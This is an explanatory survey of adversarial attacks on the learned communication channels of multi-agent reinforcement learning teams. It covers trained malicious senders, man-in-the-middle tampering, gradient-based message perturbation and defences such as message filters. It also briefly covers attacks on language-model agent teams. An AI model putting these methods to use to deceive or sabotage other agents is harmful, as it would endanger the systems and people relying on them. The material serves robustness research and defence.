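# Adversarial message attacks on communicating multi-agent reinforcement learning agents

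## How agents learn to communicate, and where an attacker can interfere

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, each run by a neural network, learn by trial and error to earn reward in a shared environment. In cooperative problems, the whole team earns a single reward. An agent usually sees only a small part of the environment, so designers often give the team a channel for messages. In many systems, the agents learn what to send instead of using a code written by engineers. A message is a vector of numbers or a symbol from a small alphabet, and it carries whatever information helped the team during training.

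An adversarial message attack uses this channel to mislead agents, which have learned to act on the messages they receive and will also act on false ones. An attacker who controls a sender, or the link between two agents, can search for false messages that lead receivers into serious mistakes. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) give the example of drones that run trained policies and exchange information over a wireless link. Someone who listens in and alters a few messages could steer a drone into danger. Researchers study these attacks mostly in simulated games. Related work concerns vehicles that share neural-network features to detect what their own sensors miss.

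### A team with partial views and one reward

The usual mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, define it for two agents and note that it extends to any number. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, which no agent sees in full. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$ and chooses an action $a_i$. The joint action moves the environment to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ and gives the team a reward $R$. A policy maps an agent's history of observations to an action. The team aims to maximise its expected return, which is the expected sum of rewards over an episode. In their running example, two robots on a grid have to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own coordinates but cannot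 see the other, and each move slightly reduces the reward.

Finding the best policies for a team like this is NEXP-complete, which rules out exact solutions for all but small problems. Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding messages does not change the worst-case complexity for any class of problem they considered. In practice, people train neural networks and accept a good policy without proof that it is optimal.

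The Dec-POMDP with communication extends the model to include messages. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) defines the extension as adding an alphabet of messages and a cost for each message sent, with zero cost for silence. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) restates the convention that an agent first takes its ordinary action and then sends a message, which every other agent receives as an additional observation.

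For the study of attacks a slightly different notation is handier. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, leave out the cost and divide communication into three steps:

- The **message policy** $v_i(m_i^{out} \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in})$ produces agent $i$'s outgoing message from its history $\tau_i$ of observations and actions and from what it has just received.
- The **aggregation** step $C(m_i^{in} \mid \mathbf{m}^{out}, i)$ combines the messages of the whole team into one input for agent $i$.
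- The **action policy** $p_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in})$ picks the action from the same history and the aggregated input.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) defines a message in this model as something other agents observe but that has no direct effect on the state or the reward. A false message can therefore do damage only through the actions of an agent that received it, or of another agent that the recipient influences in turn. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) accordingly separates an attack's success (the victim's action changes) from its impact (the team does worse). An attack can succeed without having an impact; for example, a car that brakes one step later because of a false message may still cross the junction safely.

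Most of these systems use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm has access to every agent's observations, and often the true state as well. In deployment, each agent has only its own observations and its incoming messages. Every message during training comes from a teammate with the same goal, so receivers are never rewarded for treating messages with suspicion.

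### One message, from sender to action

TarMAC (Targeted Multi-Agent Communication) is a good system for following a single message. In one task from *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018), four agents move about a picture made of coloured shapes. Each agent sees a 5×5 patch around itself and has to reach a given colour. The reward at each step is the fraction of agents standing on their goals.

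In one recorded episode, agent 2 passes over something blue at step 6. Its recurrent network (a network with a memory that it updates at every step) takes in the observation and produces two outputs. One is the next move. The other is a message in two parts, a signature $k$ of 16 numbers and a value $v$ of 32. Agent 4 is looking for blue. From its own memory its network computes a query $q$, compares it with the signature of every message, and turns the comparisons into weights:

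$$\alpha_{ji} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the signature, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The aggregated message $c_j$ enters agent 4's memory together with agent 4's own observation, and the action policy uses that memory to choose the next move. In the episode, agent 4's weight shifts to agent 2, and by step 21 agent 4 has reached the blue shape. Das and colleagues think the signature probably encoded the colour and the value encoded the location.

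An attacker who controls agent 2 could leave its movements unchanged and send a signature that matches agent 4's query, with a value that points to the wrong corner. Agent 4 would then give most of its attention to the false location. Targeting makes the design efficient, but it also lets a sender raise its own share of a receiver's input.

### The designs that the experiments attack

**CommNet** is the simplest of the learned designs. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, let every agent broadcast its hidden vector $h$, and each of the $J$ agents receives the plain average of the others:

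$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1} \sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

The agents can repeat this exchange several times within one time step before they act. Xue and colleagues instead describe CommNet as averaging the messages from the previous time step, which matches a recurrent variant in the original paper. Averaging reduces the effect of one altered message. If one sender shifts its message by $d$, the average moves by $d/(J-1)$, which is half of $d$ in a team of three and a ninth of $d$ in a team of ten. However, averaging does not limit the size of $d$.

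**TarMAC** replaces the equal shares with the attention weights described above. No weight can exceed one, but a sender influences its own weight through its signature, so TarMAC does not guarantee the dilution that protects a CommNet receiver.

**NDQ** (nearly decomposable Q-functions) trains agents to send few, short messages. In *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) draw the message from agent $i$ to agent $j$ from a Gaussian distribution whose mean is computed by a neural network. Training rewards messages that carry information about the receiver's choice of action and penalises their entropy, a measure of how much they vary. The penalty pushes useless components towards zero, and at run time agents omit components whose mean is near zero. On StarCraft tasks, this cut communication by more than 80% without reducing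 performance, and agents often coordinated using only one or two bits. An attacker therefore has fewer messages to corrupt, but receivers depend on the ones that remain.

In RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), Foerster and colleagues treat sending a discrete symbol as a second kind of action. Each agent's network estimates a Q-value, the expected future reward, for every environment action and separately for every symbol, and the agent usually picks the action and the symbol with the highest values. Their companion method, DIAL, passes real-valued messages during training, so the receiver's error signal can flow back through the channel and correct the sender. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that a continuous channel turns the team into a single large network, while discrete symbols stop gradients from passing between agents. When the channel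 is continuous, an attacker who has the networks can also use these gradients to compute which small change in a message would most alter the receiver's action.

In **observation sharing**, each agent sends what it observes instead of a learned message, and training only shapes how the receiver uses it. This requires more bandwidth, and an attacker knows in advance what every number in the message means. Standen and colleagues attacked both this method and RIAL.

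### The tasks and their rewards

In Xue and colleagues' version of **Predator-Prey**, three predators hunt six randomly moving prey on a 7×7 grid. Each predator sees the 3×3 cells around it. The team earns 10 when at least two predators try to catch the same prey at the same time. The penalty for a failed attempt is 0 or 0.5, depending on the version. An episode ends after 60 steps or when all six prey are caught, which gives the maximum return of 60. Standen and colleagues used the version with the 0.5 penalty, both on a grid and with free diagonal movement, and added a small navigation game in which three agents must find one spot.

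**Traffic Junction** comes from the CommNet paper. Cars enter a 14×14 grid with a four-way crossing, at most ten at a time, and each follows a fixed route, choosing only between gas and brake at each step. A car sees the 3×3 cells around it and can send messages to all the others. Each collision adds −10 to the reward, and each car on the grid adds $-0.01\tau$ per step, where $\tau$ is the number of steps since it arrived, so returns are negative and those closer to zero are better. Sukhbaatar and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if it contained at least one collision. Their best CommNet team failed in 1.6% of episodes, and a comparable team without a channel failed in 9.4%. A team that ignored all messages could achieve roughly the second rate, so an attack that pushes failures well above it has made communication worse than having no channel. Later papers vary the size. The easy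 version in Xue and colleagues has one junction and five cars, and the hard version has four junctions and twenty cars.

The **StarCraft** tasks are small battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard benchmark. Each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in opponent. The agents share a reward for the damage they do to enemy units, and the usual metric is the share of battles won. Xue and colleagues chose maps on which NDQ needs its channel. In one, an Overseer can locate four enemy Reapers and must tell two Roaches, the only units on its side that fight, where they are. In another, three Banelings have to blow up a Hydralisk together, because a Medivac heals it if they give it time.

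All three families reward coordination among agents that see little. This makes them sensible places to look for message attacks, but the damage measured there should not carry over directly to teams whose members can manage alone. Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that communication in Traffic Junction became less valuable as the cars' field of view grew. With no vision at all, their CommNet cars still succeeded 90% of the time by relying entirely on messages.

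### Where the attacker sits

An attacker may take over a member of the team, which is the malicious-sender case that Xue and colleagues study. The captured agent keeps its trained message and action policies and gains a third, adversarial policy, which produces a vector $\delta$ from the agent's history, its incoming messages and the message $m$ it was about to send. The agent then sends either the sum $m + \delta$ or a blend $(1-\omega)m + \omega\delta$. This is a message-only attack because the agent otherwise behaves as trained. Attacks in which the agent also takes harmful actions in the environment are a separate kind and are easier to notice.

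A man-in-the-middle attacker intercepts and alters messages on the link between honest agents. Sun and colleagues point out that this attacker is hard to find because the agents whose messages it alters keep the same policies and behavior. An attacker can also inject new messages, which Standen and colleagues distinguish from perturbation, where the number of messages is unchanged. The distinction matters when a receiver averages its messages, because each injected message adds a term to the average and reduces the share of the honest ones.

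The attacker also chooses which agents to deceive. A broadcast attack sends the same corrupted message to every agent, while a single-victim attack changes only the messages that reach one agent. A broadcast reaches more agents, but one vector has to work on all of them in their different situations, whereas a single-victim attacker can tailor the message to its victim's current situation. Studies with several corrupted agents differ on whether those agents coordinate. Xue and colleagues assume that malicious agents do not communicate with each other, to stay covert. Sun and colleagues allow them to collaborate, which is the more cautious assumption when designing a defence.

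Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the victim's model and can compute with it, a grey-box attacker has only the model of the agent it controls, and a black-box attacker has no model. Standen and colleagues assume white-box knowledge to explore the worst case, while Xue and colleagues call that setting too idealistic and describe their own as black-box. Their attacker still reads everything the captured agent reads, and it learns from the team's reward over many practice episodes, so it needs a working team to practise on.

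In the TarMAC experiments, all agents share one set of parameters, a common choice because it speeds up learning. A grey-box attacker who extracts the network from one such agent therefore has every teammate's network too, and immediately becomes a white-box attacker.

Attacks also differ in timing. An attacker could interfere with training, so that the team learns a flawed communication protocol. In the experiments on cooperative benchmarks, the attack comes during deployment, after the agents have trained in a safe environment and their policies are fixed. Even then, an attacker may prefer to attack only at some time steps. Standen and colleagues call this the tempo of the attack and list it, along with the number and size of the changes, among the factors that determine how easily a defender detects the attack.

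### How much the attacker may change

Without a limit on the attacker, comparisons between attacks mean little. Two limits, or perturbation budgets, dominate the literature.

The older one comes from research on image classifiers, where a change too small for the eye can alter the label. The attacker may replace a message $m$ by

$$m' = m + d, \qquad \lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where the norm $\lVert d \rVert$ measures the size of the change, for example as straight-line distance (the $L^2$ norm) or as the largest change in any one component (the $L^\infty$ norm). Nobody looks at these messages by eye, so the original motive has gone. What is left is the thought that a small change is harder for an automatic detector to find.

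Sun and colleagues object that many realistic attacks are stealthy but still large in this sense, such as replacing one word in a sentence or shifting a signal by a few bits. They instead limit the number of messages the attacker may change. Of the $N-1$ messages that a victim receives at each step, the attacker may change up to $C$ in any way, and the victim cannot tell which. They also assume $C < (N-1)/2$ because their defence relies on a majority of unaltered messages, though a real attacker could exceed this limit.

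Each budget allows attacks that the other rules out, as this variation on one of their examples shows. Five robots send each other positions along a line, and the victim moves to the average of the four numbers it receives. Suppose all four honest reports are 10, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $C = 1$.

- An attacker with the first budget adds 1 to every report. The average moves to 11. All four messages have changed, so the second budget forbids this attack.
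- An attacker with the second budget replaces one report by 410. The average moves to 110. That report has moved by 400, so the first budget forbids it.

The aggregation step determines which budget is more dangerous. With averaging, the attacker who makes small changes can shift the result by at most $\varepsilon$, while the attacker who alters a single report can shift it without limit. If the victim had taken the median instead, the single extreme report would have had no effect, but the four small changes would still have moved the result to 11.

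Experiments often use a mixture of limits. Standen and colleagues limit both how many of a victim's messages the attacker can change (at most $k$) and how far each can move from the original in $L^2$ distance. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) gives the attacker a probability $p$ of changing each message, by any amount. If the changes are independent, with nine incoming messages and $p = 0.2$, the attacker changes a majority in about 2% of steps, which Sun and colleagues' condition rules out. Xue and colleagues set no hard limit. They penalize the attacker in proportion to the squared distance between the original and the altered message, with a weight of 0.001, so it can make any change whose damage outweighs the penalty. The reward losses reported in these papers are therefore not directly comparable.

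The norm budget is a poor fit for discrete messages. Standen and colleagues represent RIAL's symbols as pairs of numbers, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let the attacker move each message by at most 1. Neighbouring symbols are 2 apart, so the attacker cannot turn one symbol into another. It can only send vectors that no honest agent would produce. A receiver that accepted only legal symbols could reject these vectors or round them back. For a channel that carries discrete symbols, a limit on the number of replaced messages describes the threat better.

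### What encryption can and cannot stop

Ordinary communications security helps against part of this. Encryption prevents an outsider from reading messages, and so from learning what the team's code looks like. Authentication adds a check value to each message that only the holder of a secret key can compute, so the receiver can detect a message that was altered in transit or forged by a stranger. Together, they stop a man-in-the-middle without the key from passing off false content, although the attacker can still jam the link.

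Encryption and message authentication fail against a compromised member because they establish who sent a message and that it arrived intact, but not whether its content is true. Sun and colleagues observe that an attacker may hack an agent and alter its messages before they are sent, and that networked consumer devices are a likely entry point because they usually lack sufficient protection. The hacked agent holds valid keys, so it encrypts the false message correctly and computes the correct check value, and every receiver's verification succeeds.

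Authentication still limits the attacker, because a captured agent can lie in its own name but cannot forge messages from the others. If each agent sends one message per step, the number $C$ of corrupted messages that reach a victim at each step is at most the number of captured agents. Authentication does not verify what a message says, however, and learned messages are hard to check. A receiver can compare a teammate's reported coordinates with a map or its own sensors, but it cannot do this with a vector of 32 numbers whose meaning arose in training. It can only check such a vector against the statistics of past messages or against what other senders report.

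## Training a malicious sender by reinforcement learning

An attacker that captures one member of a team can learn to send harmful messages even if it knows nothing about how the other agents process them. It sends altered messages over many episodes, watches the team's reward, and becomes more likely to repeat alterations that preceded low reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the sign of the reward reversed. Xue and colleagues presented this kind of attack in 2022 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They also trained a defence against it, retrained the attacker against that defence, and then trained both sides against each other.

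### How the adversarial policy learns

The captured agent keeps its trained policies, and only the message it sends changes. It receives an aggregated message $m^{in}$ and sends $m^{adv}$ in place of its honest message $m^{out}$. The adversarial policy takes the agent's history $\tau$, $m^{in}$ and $m^{out}$ as input and outputs a vector $\delta$. The agent forms $m^{adv}$ by adding $\delta$ to $m^{out}$ or by blending the two, with weight $\omega$ on $\delta$. If $\omega = 1$, the blend discards the honest message.

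The adversarial policy is a small network with three layers of 64 units. It outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution with a fixed covariance, from which the attacker samples $\delta$. Because of this sampling, the attacker sends slightly different messages each time it meets the same situation, and training can compare their effects.

Xue and colleagues train the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, bounded steps. The attacker maximises

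$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\right] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[(m^{out} - m^{adv})^2\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of the sampled $\delta$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The advantage $A$ measures how much better than expected the message turned out for the attacker:

$$A = -r + V(e') - V(e)$$

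Here $r$ is the team's reward at that step, $e$ stands for the attacker's three inputs $(\tau, m^{in}, m^{out})$, and $e'$ for the same inputs one step later. A second network, $V$, learns to predict the negative of the team's remaining reward.

Suppose the attacker's value network predicts that a Predator-Prey team will earn 30 more points, so $V(e) = -30$. The attacker sends a message, a predator moves away from its prey, the team earns nothing in that step, and the network now predicts that the team will earn only 22 more points. The advantage is $0 - 22 + 30 = 8$, and training makes that $\delta$ more likely in similar situations. If the team had instead caught a prey for 10 points and been predicted to earn 20 more, the advantage would have been zero. The value network matters because a false message seldom reduces the team's reward immediately. The victim first has to act on the message,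 and the missed catch may come several steps later.

Clipping limits how much one update can change the policy. Xue and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.5, so making a useful $\delta$ more than 1.5 times as likely as before does not increase the objective further.

The last term penalises distance from the honest message, but only weakly, since $\alpha = 0.001$. If the distance is a sum of squares over components, an attacker that moves each component of a 32-component message by 1 incurs a penalty of 0.032, while a single catch is worth 10.

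Once trained, the attacker needs only those three inputs. During training it also needs the team's reward at every step, which a simulator supplies. Robots in the field may not compute a reward, so an attacker would have to estimate one from what it can see of the team's performance.

### What one trained sender cost each team

Xue and colleagues chose one system for each of three practical constraints on communication: CommNet for messages that arrive late, TarMAC for messages that reach only some of the agents, and NDQ for limited bandwidth. In each task they first trained the team, then picked one agent at random and trained its adversarial policy. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals.

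The **CommNet** team played Predator-Prey with three predators, one of them malicious. At the start of the attack, the adversarial network was untrained and its output amounted to random noise, which had no obvious effect on the team's return. As training went on, the return fell by 40% in the version without a penalty for failed catches and by 33% in the version with a penalty of 0.5. This contrast is good evidence that the content of the false messages caused the drop in this team's return.

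The two percentages are not worst cases. Xue and colleagues froze the attacker once the team's return had fallen to a preset threshold, 23 for the first version and 20 for the second, so the experiment doesn't show where the return would have levelled off with more training. If the drops are measured from the clean return to the threshold, the clean returns were about 38 and 30. In the version without a penalty, where each prey is worth 10 points, the team would then have gone from catching nearly four of the six prey to catching a little over two.

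In Traffic Junction, the cars communicated using TarMAC. In the easy version, on a 7×7 grid, one malicious car among five clearly reduced the success rate, from 99.9% to 87.2% (±4.7 points). In the hard version, on an 18×18 grid with one malicious car among twenty, success fell from 94.9% to 88.75%, but the interval of ±7.3 points includes the clean rate, so the true drop could be sizeable or zero. The average drop may have been smaller because one sender among twenty supplies a smaller share of the messages. Xue and colleagues do not report how cars without communication would have done on these grids, so it is unclear whether the attacked teams would have done better by ignoring each other's messages.

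Against NDQ, the attack sharply lowered the share of StarCraft battles won, both on the map with three Banelings and on the one where an Overseer guides two Roaches. Xue and colleagues also examined the effect of the messages at a single moment on the Baneling map, with agent 0 as the malicious sender. Agents 1 and 2 each had eight actions, some of them illegal at that point, and chose the one with the highest Q-value. The false message changed agent 1's Q-values enough to make it switch to a worse action.

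The altered messages in that example look quite different from the originals, as expected with so small a penalty. Xue and colleagues used the same value of $\alpha$ throughout, so their results don't show how much a sender could achieve if it had to stay close to its honest messages.

The runs with two attackers used StarCraft teams of four agents instead of three, since two malicious agents in a team of three would have left only one honest agent to attack. The two attackers learned separately and became effective in fewer training steps than a single attacker. This setting is severe because two of the three messages each honest agent receives are false.

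### A filter between senders and receivers

Xue and colleagues propose a two-part defence that filters messages in the channel just before aggregation. An anomaly detector outputs the probability that each message needs repair, and the filter samples from these probabilities to decide which messages to treat as malicious. A reconstructor replaces those messages with its estimates of the originals, and the aggregation step combines them with the untouched messages.

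The filter's detector learns from the team's reward under attack, again through PPO, and from labels that mark which messages were malicious. The labels are included because reward alone gives poor guidance in a large space of possible messages. The filter's reconstructor learns to bring altered messages close to the originals. It also trains on benign messages, which it should leave unchanged, so that a false alarm by the detector does less harm.

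A repaired message does not have to be perfect. Xue and colleagues give the example of an agent with three actions worth 0.1, 0.9 and 0.76. The agent correctly prefers the second until a false message raises its estimate for the third to 0.93. The filter lowers that estimate to 0.85, which is still too high but below 0.9, so the agent returns to the second action.

The filter worked well against the frozen attackers. CommNet's return recovered towards its level without an attack. TarMAC's success rate rose to 96.4% in the easy version and 93.2% in the hard one, though the second figure's interval of ±8.1 points extends past 100%. NDQ won about 60% of battles on the Baneling map and about 55% on the Overseer map. The filter also restored coordination against two attackers, but needed many more training steps. Both parts of the filter were necessary, since the team recovered poorly when Xue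 and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with a generator of random messages, or removed the detector and repaired a randomly chosen agent's message.

These results depend on training the filter with knowledge of which messages were malicious and what the captured agent would otherwise have sent. The defender has this information in a simulator, but an operator who discovers an intruder in a working system does not. The operator would have to simulate attacks in advance and hope that the real attacker resembles the simulated one.

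### When both sides keep learning

Xue and colleagues froze the CommNet filter and retrained the attacker against it. The return fell by around 30% in the version without a penalty and around 20% in the version with one. A retrained attacker also clearly reduced NDQ's win rate. A filter trained against only one attacker is therefore weak protection against an attacker that can train against the filter.

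The experimenters stopped the first attacker at a threshold they chose, so comparing these losses with the earlier 40% and 33% does not show that the filter reduced the damage.

Their answer, R-MACRL, treats the contest as a zero-sum game in which the defender earns the team's return and the attacker earns its negative. The defender looks for the filter whose worst case is best:

$$\max_{\text{filter}}\ \min_{\text{attacker}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

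where $\gamma$, slightly below one, discounts later rewards. The method builds on Policy-Space Response Oracles, an algorithm that keeps a growing collection of strategies for each player. Each round has four steps:

1. Play every attacker in the collection against every filter and record the team's average return in a table.
2. Solve the table as a small game, which gives each side a mixture, that is, a probability for each of its strategies.
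3. Train a new attacker against the defender's mixture and a new filter against the attacker's mixture.
4. Add both to the collections and repeat until neither side finds anything new or the rounds run out.

A made-up example shows why mixing filters helps. Suppose filter A keeps the return at 40 against attacker 1 but only 28 against attacker 2, while filter B keeps it at 30 and 38. The worst-case return is 28 for a defender who always uses A and 30 for one who always uses B. If the defender uses A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, the average return is 34 against either attacker.

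The results below compare R-MACRL with a filter trained in the ordinary way. They are expected returns under attack with one malicious agent, and higher is better.

| System and task | Ordinary filter | R-MACRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, Predator-Prey without penalty | 40.74 ± 0.23 | 41.75 ± 0.00 | 1.01 |
| CommNet, Predator-Prey with penalty | 31.91 ± 0.94 | 35.38 ± 1.28 | 3.47 |
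| TarMAC, easy Traffic Junction | −4.24 ± 0.08 | −4.08 ± 0.04 | 0.16 |
| TarMAC, hard Traffic Junction | −9.80 ± 0.08 | −9.33 ± 0.29 | 0.47 |
| NDQ, three Banelings | 11.32 ± 0.15 | 12.36 ± 0.26 | 1.04 |
| NDQ, Overseer and two Roaches | 16.33 ± 0.54 | 17.70 ± 0.16 | 1.37 |

R-MACRL performs better in every row and the intervals do not overlap, so the gains look real, though they are modest, at roughly 2% to 11%. In the four-agent StarCraft teams with two attackers, the return rose from 15.50 to 15.86 on one map and from 17.03 to 18.39 on the other.

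Only comparisons within a row mean much. In Predator-Prey with the penalty, the R-MACRL team earns 35.38 under attack, more than the clean return of about 30 that the first attack's figures imply. On the easy junction, TarMAC with R-MACRL scores better against two attackers (−0.70) than against one (−4.08), which makes no sense if both scores use the same scale. Xue and colleagues also do not report what happens when a fresh attacker trains against the finished R-MACRL mixture, the test that exposed the single filter's weakness.

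### Trained attackers since 2022

These are early results on small teams, and later results differ in at least one respect. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, attacked two newer systems, T2MAC and I2C, in which agents learn whom to send messages to. Following the evaluation in Sun and colleagues, they trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's reward. They compared it with an attacker that sends random messages from the range of values that honest messages can take, and tested R-MACRL as a defence. The table gives the share of tasks that T2MAC teams of seven to ten agents completed.

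| Task | No attack | Random messages | Trained attacker | Trained attacker, with R-MACRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 81.2% | 32.1% | 27.8% | 33.2% |
| Cooperative Navigation | 87.4% | 37.7% | 30.1% | 39.8% |
| Traffic Junction | 91.7% | 43.6% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| Predator-Prey | 88.6% | 39.1% | 37.9% | 38.2% |

The drops are much larger than those Xue and colleagues measured on TarMAC, but training the attacker contributed little to them. Random messages did nearly as much harm as the trained attacker's in three tasks and slightly more in Traffic Junction. With I2C, the trained attacker did more harm than random messages in all four tasks, by 0.5 to 6.5 points. The harm from random messages disagrees with the CommNet experiment, where noise had no obvious effect.

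The disagreement may arise because the experiments used different kinds of noise. The untrained attacker in the CommNet experiment perturbed one agent's messages, which the receiver averaged with an honest one. Ma and colleagues' random attacker replaces a message with any legal value, which removes the true content. T2MAC also sends nearly 70% of its communication through 30% of its channels, so corrupting a busy channel should hurt more than it would in a system where every agent broadcasts. If this is right, the newer teams suffered mainly from losing information they relied on, and well-chosen false messages did only a little more harm. A study of message attacks needs a random baseline to separate these two effects.

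R-MACRL did poorly in these tests. It recovered between 0.3 and 9.7 points for T2MAC, and it slightly lowered the team's performance when nobody attacked, for example from 81.2% to 80.9% in StarCraft. Ma and colleagues blame the filter for altering correct messages. They tested R-MACRL as a competitor to their own method and give no confidence intervals, so the exact size of the shortfall is uncertain. Still, recovery was so far from complete that it is hard to assume the restoration seen in 2022 carries over to other systems.

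Their own method, DMAC, trains a different sort of adversary, one that blocks channels and leaves the content of messages alone. Each pair of agents gets a masking agent that decides at every step whether to close the channel between them, which makes 36 masking agents for a StarCraft team of nine. The adversary's reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{\sum_t \gamma^t \left(w_1 R_t + w_2 R^m_t\right) + \xi_0}$$

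where $R_t$ is the team's reward, $R^m_t$ is the number of channels closed at that step, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and $\xi_0$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator from reaching zero. Closing every channel would cost the adversary too much, so it has to find the few that the team depends on.

Ma and colleagues then retrain the team's choice of whom to message while this adversary is active, and the team spreads its communication more evenly. Under the trained message attack, T2MAC's StarCraft win rate rose from 27.8% to 60.4%, and its win rate without an attack rose to 83.7%. The team had retrained only with missing messages, yet it performed much better against false ones. This is consistent with the view that dependence on a few channels caused much of the original damage.

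Standen and colleagues object that training an attacker on reward can take far more time and computation than computing attacks from the victim's gradients, and that the resulting policy works only against the system or environment on which it trained. The CommNet experiment gives some support to the second objection, since a new filter made the old attacker largely harmless until it trained again.

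Researchers have also trained attackers against teams of language-model agents, which exchange text. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, trained a model to tamper with messages between these agents over several rounds. Their attacker is a man-in-the-middle and must keep the altered text close in meaning to the original. It succeeds when its chosen goal appears in the system's final output, whereas Xue and colleagues measured lost reward. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, instead trained a malicious member of a debating group. It lowered the group's accuracy from 69% to 25% and also worked on other models without retraining, though it declares its own answers as well as sending messages.

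## Computing harmful messages from gradients

An attacker that has a copy of the victim's network can find a harmful message without practising on the team. It runs the network on the messages the victim is about to receive and computes how a small change in each number would affect the victim's choice of action. It then changes the numbers in the direction that makes the choice worse. Unlike the training that Xue and colleagues used, this takes only a few passes through the network and no reward signal, but it requires the victim's network or a similar enough substitute.

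### From slopes to a false message

The attacker picks a loss $L$, a number that rises as the victim's decision gets worse for the team. The gradient of the loss with respect to the message $m$ is a list of slopes, one for each component of $m$. If the slope for the third component is −2, lowering that component by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.2.

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, explain the one-step method with a linear model. If the slopes are $w$ everywhere, a change $d$ raises the loss by $w \cdot d$. When no component may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker gains most by moving every component by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does the same with a neural network:

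$$m' = m + \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_m L(m)\big)$$

With slopes of 0.5, −2 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the message changes by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the loss rises by 0.35. The gains add up across components, so an attacker can raise the loss more by altering a long message than a short one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced FGSM for image classifiers and hypothesized that neural networks behave too linearly to resist it. One network in that paper misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

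The slopes at the honest message may be wrong further away, because a network is not really linear. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was built for speed and does not look for the best possible change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes several small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

$$m^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(m^{(t)} + \alpha \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(m^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

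Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any message outside the perturbation budget to the nearest allowed point. With an $L^2$ budget, it does this by shrinking the total change to the maximum allowed length. Standen and colleagues use 20 steps of 0.1 with a limit of 1. If the steps all point the same way, the message reaches the limit by the tenth step, and the attacker can use the remaining steps to search along the edge of the allowed region.

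PGD is normally a stronger attack than FGSM, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard test for defences. However, *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on learned messages. FGSM with strength 0.3 reduced the success rate of CroMAC, a system designed to tolerate corrupted messages, from 99.3% to 6.0% on a small coordination task called Hallway. Five-step PGD with the same strength reduced it only to 39.5%.

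Song and colleagues' one-step FGSM attack probably did more damage than their five-step PGD attack because its budget let it change the message more. FGSM moves every component by 0.3 of a typical large value, while PGD has to stay within an $L^2$ ball. In a message of 128 numbers, moving each by 0.3 units covers a straight-line distance of $0.3\sqrt{128}$, or about 3.4 units, which is well outside a ball with a radius of 0.3 or 1. These figures therefore do not show that one step is better than five.

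*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* compares gradient attacks with noise on messages whose components lie between −1 and 1. FGSM moved each component by 1, and PGD took five steps of 0.3. A third attacker drew ten random messages and sent the one that most reduced the probability of the victim's best action, which requires running the network but not computing gradients. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 did the least harm of the four. Part of the difference is again due to the size of the change, since this noise moves a component by only 0.4 on average.

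The same kind of calculation applies wherever agents share a neural network's output, including the intermediate features that Tu, Wang and colleagues attacked in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021).

### The attacker's own agent as a stand-in victim

An attacker who captures one agent gets that agent's network but cannot see what its teammates observe. It also has a problem with timing. All agents send their messages at the same moment, so the attacker has to commit to its message before it knows what the others are sending. Ma and Li (2023), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack on Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, deal with both problems by letting the captured agent play the victim. At each time step, their attacker does the following:

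1. It feeds its own agent the current observation and the messages received at the previous step, and notes which action the agent prefers.
2. For each of those received messages, it computes the signs of the changes that would make the preferred action less likely.
3. It averages these candidate changes over the senders.
4. It takes the sign of each component of the average, multiplies by $\varepsilon$, adds the result to its own agent's honest message and sends it to everyone.

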